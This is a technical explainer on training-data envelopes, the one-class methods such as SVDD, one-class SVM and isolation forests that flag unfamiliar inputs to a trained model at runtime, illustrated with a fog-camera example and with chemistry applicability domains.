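# Training-data envelopes: learning a region around the training inputs to flag unfamiliar inputs at runtime

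## Why a trained system needs a check on its inputs

A training-data envelope is a compact description of the region that a machine-learning model's training inputs occupy. Engineers fit the envelope to those inputs and store it with the system. While the system runs, a monitor compares each new input with the envelope and raises an alarm if the input falls outside it. The monitor checks only whether the input resembles the training data, not whether the model's answer is correct.

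A trained model needs a check on its inputs because it returns an answer to anything in the right format. Suppose a car has a forward camera and a model that sorts each camera frame into "vehicle ahead" or "clear road", and its makers trained the model only on footage from clear days. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a similar system, designed for freeways in daytime and good weather, which would ideally check for fog or rain and not operate in them. Without that check, the model keeps classifying frames when the car drives into fog. The model is a long formula whose constants were fixed by training, and it still turns each frame's grid of pixel values into one number per class. A last step, the softmax function, converts those numbers into percentages that add up to 100 across the two classes, so no output indicates that a frame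 is unlike the training footage.

### Why the model's own confidence is a poor warning

The largest of those percentages is the model's confidence, and the simplest check is to distrust the model whenever its confidence is low. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, explains that a well-trained classifier's outputs approximate the probability of each class given the input. Confidence is therefore low where classes overlap, that is, where similar training inputs carried different labels. Declining to classify below some confidence level catches these doubtful cases, and in medical screening a human expert can then take them over.

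Unfamiliar inputs are a separate matter, as Bayes' rule makes plain:

P(vehicle | x) = p(x | vehicle) × P(vehicle) / p(x)

Here x is the input, and p(x) measures how common such inputs are overall. Suppose the two classes are equally frequent, and a certain foggy frame has a density of 10⁻¹² among frames with a vehicle and 10⁻⁹ among frames of clear road. Both densities are tiny, so almost no training frame looked like this one. But dividing by p(x), which is also tiny, leaves only their relative size, and the result is 99.9% "clear road". This calculation also assumes that the model's percentages match the true ones, which nothing ensures in a region without training data.

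*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies a large family of neural networks, those built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many pieces, and within each piece every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input that is scaled up far enough enters a piece that it never leaves. The gaps between the class scores then grow in proportion to the distance, and softmax applies an exponential to those gaps. If two classes have scores of 2t and t at distance t, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which gives 73% at t = 1, 99.3% at t = 5 and 99.995% at t = 10. The paper proves that confidence tends to 100% in almost every direction, provided that no two classes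 have identical slopes in the outer pieces. Rescaling the percentages afterwards does not prevent this.

Pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, so a photograph cannot move outward without limit, and the theorem does not directly apply to camera images. The same paper's experiments are closer to the fog case. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. Its average confidence was 95% on new CIFAR-10 pictures and 80% on the house numbers. A confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures also accepted 78% of the house numbers and 82% of images of blurred random noise.

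Other designs avoid this runaway confidence. In a radial basis function network, which computes its scores from distances to stored training points, the percentages provably even out as an input moves away from all of those points. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data. This solves the problem the theorem describes, but it helps less with fog. A foggy motorway still has lanes and a horizon, so it is only a short way beyond the training data, and the proof doesn't cover what the network does there.

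### The parts of an envelope monitor

An envelope monitor measures how far the input is from the training data and does not use the class percentages. The car example can show the monitor's parts in order, with invented numbers.

The monitor takes one camera frame as input and computes its features, which are the numbers the designer uses to define the region. Features may be measured variables or a network's internal activations. Here they are the frame's average brightness and its contrast, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that over all the clear-day training frames, brightness averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and contrast averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The designer summarizes these hours of footage with a rectangle that extends three standard deviations to either side of each average, so its four limits are 0.25 and 0.85 for brightness and 0.15 and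 0.45 for contrast.

The score measures how far a frame lies from the training data. In this example, it is the number of standard deviations between the frame and the average, on whichever feature is further off. The monitor flags any input whose score is above the threshold, which here is 3. A foggy frame with brightness 0.60 and contrast 0.10 is half a standard deviation from the average in brightness and four in contrast, so its score is 4 and the monitor flags it.

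The last step is the response, which is what the rest of the system does about the alarm, such as slowing down, switching to another sensor or handing over to the driver. The response has to come in time. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, includes a component that should detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating whether it does, based on nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the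 inquiry covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, asks how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise. The case concerns visibility and does not establish whether Tesla's training data lacked such scenes or whether its check resembles an envelope, but the same questions about delay apply to any runtime monitor.

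### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs, false alarms and misses

A familiar, or in-distribution, input comes from the same source as the training data. For the car, that means another frame from a clear day. An unfamiliar input, usually called out-of-distribution (OOD), comes from a different source. These terms describe only where an input comes from, so the model can be wrong on a familiar input and right on an unfamiliar one. An input can also be unfamiliar even when it falls within the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system's makers specify that it should work, because the training data may cover those conditions badly.

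A monitor can raise a false alarm by classifying a familiar input as outside the region, or miss an unfamiliar input by classifying it as inside. On a clear day, the blank white side of a lorry might fill the frame and lower the contrast to 0.12, which is below the rectangle's lower edge and would trigger a false alarm. An overturned trailer in bright sun, which the training footage never showed, may have ordinary brightness and contrast, so the monitor would miss it. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 would catch thinner fog but cause more false alarms. It would not catch the trailer, because neither feature measures what is unusual about it.

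Some unfamiliar inputs, called near OOD, closely resemble the training data, while far OOD inputs do not. The difference is a matter of degree. Hein and colleagues do not use these terms, but they tested a classifier trained on handwritten digits with both kinds of input. Its average confidence was 99% on new digits, 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on pictures of clothing and 49% on grey-scale photographs. A confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of digits also accepted 37% of the letters but only 0.3% of the photographs. For this network, confidence was nearly enough to screen out photographs, but it worked much less well on letters. The CIFAR-10 network's results on plain noise show that even far inputs can pass.

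### Learning the region without examples of the outside

An envelope can flag bad inputs that its designer did not anticipate, which a classifier trained on good and bad examples may miss. Suppose the car's makers collected frames of fog, snow and darkness, labeled them "bad", and trained a second classifier to tell good frames from bad ones. For the conditions they collected, this may well work better than an envelope. But the classifier only places a boundary between two collections of examples, so an input that resembles neither still lands on one side or the other. If all the bad examples were foggy, the classifier might learn that low contrast is bad. It would then pass a frame of harsh black and white stripes from a faulty sensor, with a contrast of 0.9. The rectangle excludes that frame because it bounds the familiar data on every side, and 0.9 lies above its upper edge of 0.45.

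Nobody can collect examples of every unfamiliar input a system might meet. The National Academies describe many safety-critical systems as operating in open worlds, where new kinds of vehicle or new diseases appear even under the conditions the system was designed for. In other fields, examples of abnormal behavior are scarce. *Novelty detection for the identification of abnormalities* presents a way to detect unusual vibrations in jet engines without them, since the method only needs to define the normal class, which it learns from normal examples.

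Hein and colleagues also tested how well training a network on one kind of unfamiliar input lowers its confidence on other kinds. They retrained the CIFAR-10 network so that half of every training batch consisted of noise images, altered to provoke high confidence, and penalised any confidence the network showed on them. Average confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%, the level at which the network rates all ten classes equally likely. On house numbers, which were not used in the retraining, it fell from 80% to 26%. But on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 but show other classes of object, it stayed at 76%.

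Without examples of unfamiliar inputs, designers can estimate how often a monitor will raise a false alarm, but not how often it will miss an unfamiliar input, because that depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive. Designers who have some foggy footage can therefore still use it to test the envelope, but a good result on fog is not evidence about snow.

### Data envelopes, flight envelopes and safety envelopes

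Engineers also use the word "envelope" for an aircraft's flight envelope, the set of combinations of airspeed, altitude and load within which it can fly safely. Beyond that physical boundary, the wing stalls or the structure takes more force than it can bear. The boundary of a data envelope marks only where the training examples stop. An aircraft cruising at a normal speed over snow is within its flight envelope, but images from its landing-site camera may be outside the data envelope if the training images contained no snow. Conversely, data from a stalling aircraft could be inside the data envelope of a model trained on recordings of stalls.

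A safety envelope limits what a system does, for instance by requiring a minimum gap to the vehicle in front. In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, a 2018 proposal for aircraft and cars, Rushby describes two kinds of monitor. One compares current inputs with a compact representation of the training inputs, and the other checks the system's behaviour against explicit safety rules. For lane-keeping, the second monitor would not need to find the lane, only to check for obstacles and anything coming towards the car. The two monitors can disagree. If a car creeps through fog with a long gap ahead, it stays within its safety envelope, but its camera frames are outside the data envelope. If a car tailgates on a sunny day, its frames are inside the data envelope, but it breaks its safety envelope.

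### Early work on novelty detection

The idea is about as old as the industrial use of neural networks and was first called novelty detection. Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* observed that, in fault monitoring, the problem is most acute when the available knowledge and data yield only an incomplete list of classes. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) argued that industry was reluctant to adopt neural networks because it was hard to demonstrate that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use, and that inputs unlike the training data were an important potential source of error. The paper examined how the reliability of a network's outputs relates to the novelty of its inputs, and gave a quantitative procedure for measuring that novelty. Its test case was the monitoring of pipelines that carry oil, water and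 gas together.

In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) modelled the "normal" states of a system as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, adding clusters as the training data required. After training, they used the threshold for adding a cluster to decide whether new data were novel. They used the method to detect epileptic seizures in medical recordings.

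Pierre Courrieu's *Three Algorithms for Estimating the Domain of Validity of Feedforward Neural Networks*, also from 1994, starts from the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. The choice between density and shape affects which inputs are flagged. If the training footage contains bright scenes and dark scenes but nothing in between, a frame of medium brightness lies inside the hull, but a measure of how densely the training data fill that spot would mark it as novel.

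## The smallest region that holds most of the data

Courrieu's hull and a density estimate treat the frame of medium brightness differently because they approximate different regions. A designer has to decide which region the envelope should approximate before choosing how to fit it. Statisticians define such regions in three ways, each starting from P, the probability distribution of familiar inputs.

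### Support, level sets and minimum-volume sets

The *support* of P is the smallest closed region that contains all of the probability, so a familiar input falls outside it with probability zero. For many distributions, the support is too large to be useful. A bell curve, for example, gives every stretch of the line some probability, so its support is the entire line, and a monitor that used it would never raise an alarm.

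A *density level set* leaves out regions where familiar inputs are sparse. If p(x) is the density of familiar inputs at x, the level set at a cutoff τ contains every point where p(x) ≥ τ.

A *minimum-volume set* starts from the false-alarm budget α, the share of familiar inputs that the designer allows the monitor to reject. Among all regions G that hold at least 1 − α of the probability, it is the one with the least volume:

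minimise volume(G) subject to P(G) ≥ 1 − α

Volume here means length in one dimension, area in two, and so on. For a bell curve and α = 0.05, the smallest region is the interval within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) treats the support as the special case in which the region must hold all of the probability.

The envelope's volume is a proxy for the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor will miss, which nobody can measure in advance. If unfamiliar inputs were spread evenly over a large box containing the envelope, that share would be the envelope's volume divided by the box's volume. Real unfamiliar inputs are less evenly spread. Fog, for example, lowers the contrast of frames. A small volume is a sensible default when the designer knows nothing about what inputs will arrive, but it does not guarantee few misses.

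Every level set is also a minimum-volume set for the probability it holds. Let L be a level set with cutoff τ that holds probability exactly 1 − α, and let G be any other region that holds at least as much. Both regions include their overlap, so the part of G outside L must hold at least as much probability as the part of L outside G. The density is below τ everywhere in the first part and at least τ everywhere in the second, so the first part must have at least as much volume. G therefore has at least as much volume as L.

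A minimum-volume set may not be a level set if the density is flat at the cutoff. Scott and Nowak state that for any minimum-volume set there is a cutoff τ such that the set contains the region where p(x) > τ and lies within the region where p(x) ≥ τ. If the points where p(x) = τ have no volume, these two regions coincide and the set is a level set. Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015), in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, assume that the density has no flat parts.

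Scott and Nowak prefer fixing the share 1 − α to fixing the cutoff τ, partly because τ depends on the units. Changing two features from metres to centimetres divides the density by 10,000, so the designer would have to change τ too, but the smallest region that holds 95% of familiar inputs stays the same. That region can still change if the designer rescales a feature unevenly, for example by taking its logarithm. If the brightness of the frames is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1, all regions within that range that hold 90% of the frames are the same size. On a logarithmic scale, the dark end takes up more room for the same number of frames, so the smallest region that holds 90% leaves out every frame darker than 0.19.

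### Enclosing two discs

Suppose open-road and tunnel frames are equally common, and the car's two features place each kind evenly within its own disc of radius 1, with the discs' centres 10 apart. The discs have a total area of 2π, about 6.3. The table lists several shapes that contain both.

| Shape | Area | Share of the shape that is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One enclosing disc | 113 | 94% |
| One enclosing rectangle | 24 | 74% |
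| Convex hull | 23 | 73% |
| Two squares | 8 | 21% |
| The two discs themselves | 6.3 | 0% |

None of these shapes causes a false alarm, so a test on familiar inputs cannot distinguish between them. They differ in which unfamiliar inputs they accept. For example, an input halfway between the clusters, perhaps a frame from a half-lit underpass, is inside the large disc, the rectangle and the hull, but outside the two squares.

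The density in the example is also flat, at 1/(2π), or about 0.16, throughout both discs and zero elsewhere. A level set with a positive cutoff therefore contains either both discs or nothing. With α = 0.05, any part of the discs that covers 95% of their area is a minimum-volume set, with an area of 5.97.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center ran nearly this test in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. They drew 1,000 points from two discs of radius 1.5, with centres about 7.1 apart, and compared several fitted regions with the true one. The convex hull's overlap with the true region was 49% of the area of their union. Simple geometry gives about 50% even with unlimited data.

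In practice, P is unknown and the designer has only a sample. One direct approach is to pick a family of shapes and choose the smallest member that holds enough of the training points. Scott and Nowak prove how well this works. For a family of N shapes, n independent training points and a tolerance ε, they consider every shape that holds at least 1 − α − ε of the training points and take the smallest. The chosen region can fail by holding less than 1 − α − 2ε of the true probability, or by being larger than the best shape in the family. The chance of either failure is at most

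2N × exp(−nε²/2)

In the car example, if each of the four limits of the brightness and contrast rectangle falls on one of 100 grid values, there are about 24.5 million possible rectangles. With ε = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, about 414,000 training frames are enough. A camera at 30 frames a second records that many in under four hours, but the proof assumes independent examples, and neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. The guarantee is also only relative to other members of the family. If the data fill two distant discs and the family contains only single rectangles, the chosen rectangle will span the gap between them however much footage the makers collect.

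### A sphere around the data

Tax and Duin, of Delft University of Technology, developed a method that starts with a very simple shape and then makes it flexible. Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, enclose the training data in the smallest possible sphere. The method is now usually called support vector data description, or SVDD. If the sphere has centre a and radius R, the method minimises

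R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training point xᵢ

The slack ξᵢ measures how far training point i lies outside the sphere, and the constant C sets how heavily slack is penalized. If C is large, the sphere encloses every training point, while a smaller C allows it to shrink and leave out a few outlying points.

To solve the problem, attach a multiplier βᵢ ≥ 0 to each distance constraint and another, γᵢ ≥ 0, to each condition ξᵢ ≥ 0. This gives the Lagrangian

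R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ − Σᵢ βᵢ (R² + ξᵢ − ‖xᵢ − a‖²) − Σᵢ γᵢ ξᵢ

At the optimum, its derivatives with respect to R, a and ξᵢ are zero, which gives three conditions:

- Σᵢ βᵢ = 1
- a = Σᵢ βᵢ xᵢ
- βᵢ = C − γᵢ, so βᵢ lies between 0 and C

The centre is therefore a weighted average of the training points, with the βᵢ as weights. Substituting these conditions back leaves a problem in the weights alone, known as the dual:

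maximise Σᵢ βᵢ (xᵢ·xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢ βⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ)

subject to Σᵢ βᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ C

A multiplier can be positive only when its constraint holds with equality. Training points strictly inside the sphere therefore get a weight of zero, points outside get the full weight C, and points on the surface get a weight from zero to C. The points with positive weight are the *support vectors*. The other points have no effect on the centre or the radius, so the monitor doesn't have to store them.

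The dual can be checked on the two discs, with centres at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and C high enough that no training point stays outside. With dense data, the support vectors are the leftmost point, (−1, 0), and the rightmost, (11, 0), each with weight ½, and they alone determine the circle. The first sum in the dual is ½ × 1 + ½ × 121 = 61, and the second is the squared length of the centre (5, 0), which is 25. The difference, 36, is R², so the radius is 6 and the area 113, as in the table.

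For a new input z, the monitor calculates the squared distance to the centre,

‖z − a‖² = z·z − 2 Σᵢ βᵢ (z·xᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢ βⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ)

and raises an alarm if it exceeds R². The double sum does not involve z, so the designer can compute it once and store it. In the two-disc example, this score is lowest at (5, 0), in the middle of the gap, where there are no training data at all.

The sphere becomes flexible because the training data enter the dual and the test only through the products xᵢ·xⱼ and z·xᵢ. The designer can replace each product with a kernel, a function that equals the product of the two points after a fixed mapping into a space with many more dimensions. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

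K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

It is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. Nobody has to carry out the mapping itself. The method still fits a sphere in the larger space, but the matching region in the original features can bend, have holes or split into separate pieces. (A later "deep" version replaces the fixed mapping with a trained neural network.)

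With the Gaussian kernel, K(z, z) is always 1, and the test for a new input simplifies to

Σᵢ βᵢ K(z, xᵢ) ≥ ρ

where ρ collects all the constants. Each support vector contributes a bump, and the monitor accepts an input if the bumps at that spot add up to enough. This kernel sum is high near the training data and low far away, so its negative can serve as the monitor's score.

### The one-class support vector machine

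Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, use a plane instead of a sphere. Their method, the one-class support vector machine or one-class SVM, maps each training point xᵢ to its image Φ(xᵢ) in the larger space. It then looks for a plane that separates as many of the images as possible from the origin, as far from the origin as it can. The method minimises

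½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here w sets the plane's direction, ρ sets its offset, and n is the number of training points. The designer chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1.

Separating the data from the origin makes sense with a Gaussian kernel, even though the origin has no special meaning for brightness or contrast. Because K(x, x) = 1, the kernel maps every input to a point on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin. Because K is always positive, these points are all less than 90 degrees apart, so they sit on one part of the sphere and a plane can slice off the cap that contains them. A very remote input maps to a point almost at right angles to every training point, so it lands on the origin's side of the plane.

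The parameter ν is an upper bound on the share of training points left outside the region. Suppose that m training points are strictly outside at the optimum. Lowering ρ by a tiny amount δ raises the objective by δ through the term −ρ, but it also reduces the slack of each of the m points by δ, which lowers the objective by mδ/(νn). If m were larger than νn, the objective would fall overall, so the solution would not have been optimal. Hence m ≤ νn.

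The dual of the problem gives a matching limit on storage. It minimises

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢ βⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) subject to Σᵢ βᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1/(νn)

No weight can exceed 1/(νn), and the weights must add up to 1, so at least νn points need a positive weight. With 1,000 training points and ν = 0.05, at most 50 points are outside and at least 50 are support vectors. Thomas and colleagues restate a result from Schölkopf and colleagues that the share of points outside and the share that are support vectors both approach ν as the sample grows, if the data come from a continuous distribution and the kernel is smooth enough, as the Gaussian is.

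The one-class SVM and SVDD give the same region whenever K(x, x) is the same for every x, as it is for the Gaussian kernel. The first sum in the SVDD dual is then constant because the weights add up to 1, so maximising the dual means minimising the double sum, which is the one-class SVM's dual. The limits on the weights also match if C = 1/(νn). Geometrically, the images all lie on the surface of one sphere, so enclosing them in a smaller ball and separating them with a plane both select a cap. Christensen and colleagues left SVDD out of their comparison because of this equivalence.

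With ordinary dot products instead of a Gaussian kernel, the two methods give different regions. SVDD encloses the two discs in a single disc of area 113, wherever the pair lies. The one-class SVM returns a half-plane, which has infinite area, and its edge changes if the designer measures the features from a different zero point.

The bound on ν applies to the training points and doesn't guarantee anything about new inputs or the shape of the region. Thomas and colleagues drew 1,000 points from two round bell-shaped clusters with a standard deviation of 1 and centres about 7.1 apart. The smallest region that holds 95% of this distribution is almost exactly two discs of radius 2.45. They set ν to 0.05, the natural choice for a 95% region, and tried many kernel widths, but none gave a good approximation. Even the best width, which they picked by comparing each result with the true region, gave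 a boundary that followed the quirks of the sample.

They got much better regions by setting ν to 0.4, which leaves far too many points outside, and then moving the threshold until 95% of a held-out sample fell inside. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. A mathematical result explains why a higher ν can help. In *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, Vert and Vert (2006) prove that the one-class SVM converges to a density level set as the sample grows and the kernel width shrinks to zero in step. Thomas and colleagues explain more precisely that the kernel sum approaches the true density up to a cap and stays flat above it. The method therefore learns only the sparse outer part of the distribution. Raising ν makes that part larger, so the 95% boundary no longer lies at its edge.

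### Choosing the kernel width

The width σ sets how far each training point's influence reaches. If there is one training point at the centre of each disc, both points are support vectors with weight ½, and the threshold ρ is the kernel sum at either of them. The monitor accepts the midpoint, which is 5 away from both, if the kernel sum there is at least ρ.

| Width σ | Kernel sum at a training point | Kernel sum at the midpoint | Midpoint |
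|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.000004 | outside |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | outside |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.61 | inside |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.88 | inside |

The midpoint's classification changes at a width of about 4.5. Beyond that width, the two clusters merge into one region, and the midpoint counts as more typical than the training points. As σ grows further, the squared distance between the images of x and y approaches ‖x − y‖²/σ², which is the original squared distance rescaled. The kernel then has no effect on the region's shape, and with the discs full of data, the region returns to the plain enclosing disc of area 113.

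A very narrow kernel causes the opposite problem. Suppose each disc contains 100 training points, typically about 0.18 apart, and σ is 0.02. The kernel between neighbouring points is then practically zero, so the double sum in the dual reduces to the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when every point has the same weight, 1/n. The kernel sum at each training point is 1/n, and so is the threshold. The envelope shrinks to a tiny separate region around each training point, and a new input passes only if it almost exactly copies one of them. This envelope does almost perfectly on both measures in the definition of a minimum-volume set, because it accepts all the training data and has almost no area, but it rejects almost every familiar input that wasn't in the training data.

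This difficulty is common to one-class learning. As Tax and Duin (2001) point out, an ordinary classifier has examples on both sides of its boundary, but here the data support the boundary from one side only, which makes it hard to decide how closely the boundary should fit. The training data alone cannot determine σ, because a narrower kernel can always fit them more closely.

Held-out familiar inputs provide part of the missing evidence for choosing a width. For each candidate width, Thomas and colleagues fit the kernel sum to 80% of the data and set the threshold so that the region contains a given share of the other 20%. They repeat this for shares between 91% and 99% and choose the width whose regions have the smallest volume overall. Kernels that are too wide do badly because their regions cover empty space. Narrow ones do too, because the threshold has to be very low before the small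 regions around the training points grow enough to include the held-out points. On 2,000 points in the shape of two interlocking crescents, they chose a width of 0.15 from candidates between 0.01 and 0.5.

The procedure needs the volume of an irregular region, which has no formula. Thomas and colleagues estimate it by scattering random points evenly over a box around the data and multiplying the box's volume by the fraction that land inside the region. For the two discs in their 24-unit rectangle, about 26% of the points would land inside, which gives an area of 6.3. With more features, this fraction can shrink exponentially, and they advise against such measures beyond about ten dimensions.

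Random points can also take the place of the missing class. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines* (Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, 2006) compares one-class methods with a two-class method that generates artificial points and trains a classifier to separate them from the data, while keeping the share of rejected data below a limit. If the artificial points are evenly spread, the share of them that the classifier accepts is proportional to the volume of the accepted region, so minimising one minimises the other. The artificial points only penalise the classifier for accepting empty space, and are not meant to represent real unfamiliar inputs such as fog or snow.

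Christensen and colleagues' results show how much the choice of parameters matters. They measured each method by the area under its precision–recall curve, where 1 means that some threshold reproduces the true region perfectly. For the one-class SVM, they chose ν and the kernel width from three candidates each, using the average margin on the training data. It scored 0.997 on the two discs, among the best results. On a curved, banana-shaped region it scored 0.337, about the same as the convex hull's 0.332, as one would expect from a kernel too wide to follow the bend. A kernel density estimate scored 0.986 on the same region, so the shape can be learned accurately.

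### Storage and query cost of other methods

Several other methods approximate the same target, at very different costs in storage and in work for each new input.

An ellipsoid is the easiest such region to compute. If the familiar inputs follow a multivariate bell curve, the minimum-volume sets are exactly ellipsoids, and the designer needs only the average of each feature and the covariances, which describe how the features vary together. For other shapes, a single ellipsoid can be much larger than necessary. For example, an ellipse with the proportions given by the two-disc data needs an area of 39 to contain both discs. A mixture of several ellipsoidal bell curves, like the sum of clusters that Roberts and Tarassenko used, solves this with little extra computation.

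A kernel density estimate places an equal bump on each of the n training points, adds them up and cuts off the result at some level. Thomas and colleagues note that this is the one-class SVM's kernel sum with ν = 1, because every weight must then equal 1/n. With a smaller ν, the SVM can store only a fraction of the training points. Its kernel sum may then estimate the density poorly in the well-populated interior, but it only has to be accurate near the envelope's boundary. On 500 points from two bell-shaped clusters, Thomas and colleagues found that their calibrated one-class SVM and a kernel density estimate did about equally well with two or three features, but the density estimate deteriorated much faster than the SVM with four to eight.

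The nearest-neighbour method scores a new input by its distance to its k-th closest training point. It needs no fitting, but it has to store all the training data.

An isolation forest scores points without measuring distances. It builds many trees, each of which repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a random feature until the points are separated. A point far from the others tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a point in a crowd, so the score depends on the average number of splits over all trees. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, chose the method partly because its computation grows only linearly with the size of the dataset, which they call a major advantage over nearest neighbours.

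The next table lists the computing resources needed for 100,000 training inputs with ten features each. The forest has 200 trees, each built from 256 randomly chosen inputs and limited to eight levels.

| Method | Stored | Work for each new input |
|---|---|---|
| One ellipsoid | 65 numbers | about 100 multiplications |
| One-class SVM, ν = 0.01 | at least 1,000 points with weights, or 11,000 numbers | at least 1,000 kernel values |
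| Isolation forest | up to 51,000 splits | at most 1,600 comparisons |
| Kernel density estimate | all 100,000 points, or 1,000,000 numbers | 100,000 kernel values |
| Nearest neighbours | all 100,000 points, or 1,000,000 numbers | 100,000 distances, fewer with a search index |

A one-class SVM stores less than the full training set, but the amount grows with the set because at least a fraction ν of the training points must be support vectors. The better-shaped regions that Thomas and colleagues obtained with ν = 0.4 need a lot of storage, because each model keeps at least 40% of the points it was fitted to and the final envelope averages several models.

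In the comparison by Christensen and colleagues, a mixture of at most eight bell curves offered the best trade-off. It scored 0.997 on the two discs, 0.983 on the banana and 0.882 on a region with five features, where it came first. The isolation forest scored 0.972, 0.821 and 0.675 on the same regions. The regions were artificial and evenly filled with 1,000 points, so the ranking might be different for real sensor data.

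A forest can also be reduced to the training points that outline the data, much as SVDD keeps only its support vectors. In *Reduced Robust Random Cut Forest for Out-Of-Distribution detection in machine learning models*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) build a small forest of random trees, then insert the remaining training points one at a time and measure how much each insertion increases the total depth of the trees. They keep a point if it pushes many others deeper, which happens in sparse areas, and otherwise delete it. At runtime, the monitor inserts the new input in the same way, measures the change and removes the input. It raises an alarm if the change is at least as large as the largest change caused by any kept point.

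The method was tested on a simulated car whose braking controller had been trained to stop before a stationary obstacle from starting speeds of 40 to 70 miles per hour. The monitor used distance, speed and road friction as its features. It raised no alarm when conditions matched the training. When the car started at 75 miles per hour, the controller failed to stop in time and the monitor raised an alarm. The same happened when the starting speed was within the training range but the obstacle was moving slowly towards the car.

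## Regions built from measured operating conditions

Vardhan and Sztipanovits' braking test uses distance, speed and road friction as features, all of which an engineer can measure and interpret. If an envelope built from a few such variables rejects an input, the engineer can check which variable or combination was unusual. Chemical regulators have asked for envelopes of this kind, called *applicability domains*, since 2004.

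### Applicability domains in chemistry

A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity to fish, from descriptors. These are numbers that characterise the molecule, such as its weight. OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), agreed by the organisation's member countries, list five things that should accompany such a model. The third is "a defined domain of applicability". The stated reason is that these models simplify, so they are reliable only for certain types of structure, ranges of properties and mechanisms of action.

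In the European Union, a QSAR result may replace a laboratory test only if the substance falls within the model's domain, under *Annex XI General Rules for Adaptation of the Standard Testing Regime* (2020), part of the chemicals regulation REACH. Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), regulators should check each substance separately and normally disregard a prediction that is clearly outside the domain. The framework doesn't prescribe a method for defining the domain. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of thyroid hormone disruption, found no explicitly defined domain for 32 of them, about 37%.

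OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship [(Q)SAR] Models* (2007) illustrates the idea with a model that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight. Suppose its training data are ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, which have two, three, four, six and seven carbon atoms. Pentanol, with five, is inside the domain because it has the same kind of structure and an intermediate weight. Methanol, with one, and octanol, with eight, are outside.

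With several descriptors, the simplest domain is a range box, which runs from the lowest to the highest training value of each descriptor. As the two discs showed, both a box and a convex hull can enclose a lot of empty space. A box also ignores correlations between descriptors, unless the modeller first replaces the descriptors with principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of them. A hull takes much longer to compute as descriptors are added.

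A hull can also be too strict. It passes through the outermost training points, so it leaves no margin for a new chemical slightly beyond them. In *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, the hull and a density estimate placed more test chemicals outside the training region than any other method, which limited the use of the models. Most chemicals that the methods rejected lay towards the edges of the training data.

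### The leverage rule

A common alternative measures how far a chemical is from the average of the training set. Let X be a table with one row for each of the n training chemicals and one column for each descriptor, plus a column of ones. If x is the matching row for a new chemical, its *leverage* is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

The leverages of the training chemicals always add up to p, the number of columns in X, because their sum is the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX, the identity matrix of size p. The average training leverage is therefore p/n. The usual warning value is three times that:

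h* = 3p/n

With a single descriptor, the formula reduces to

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)²

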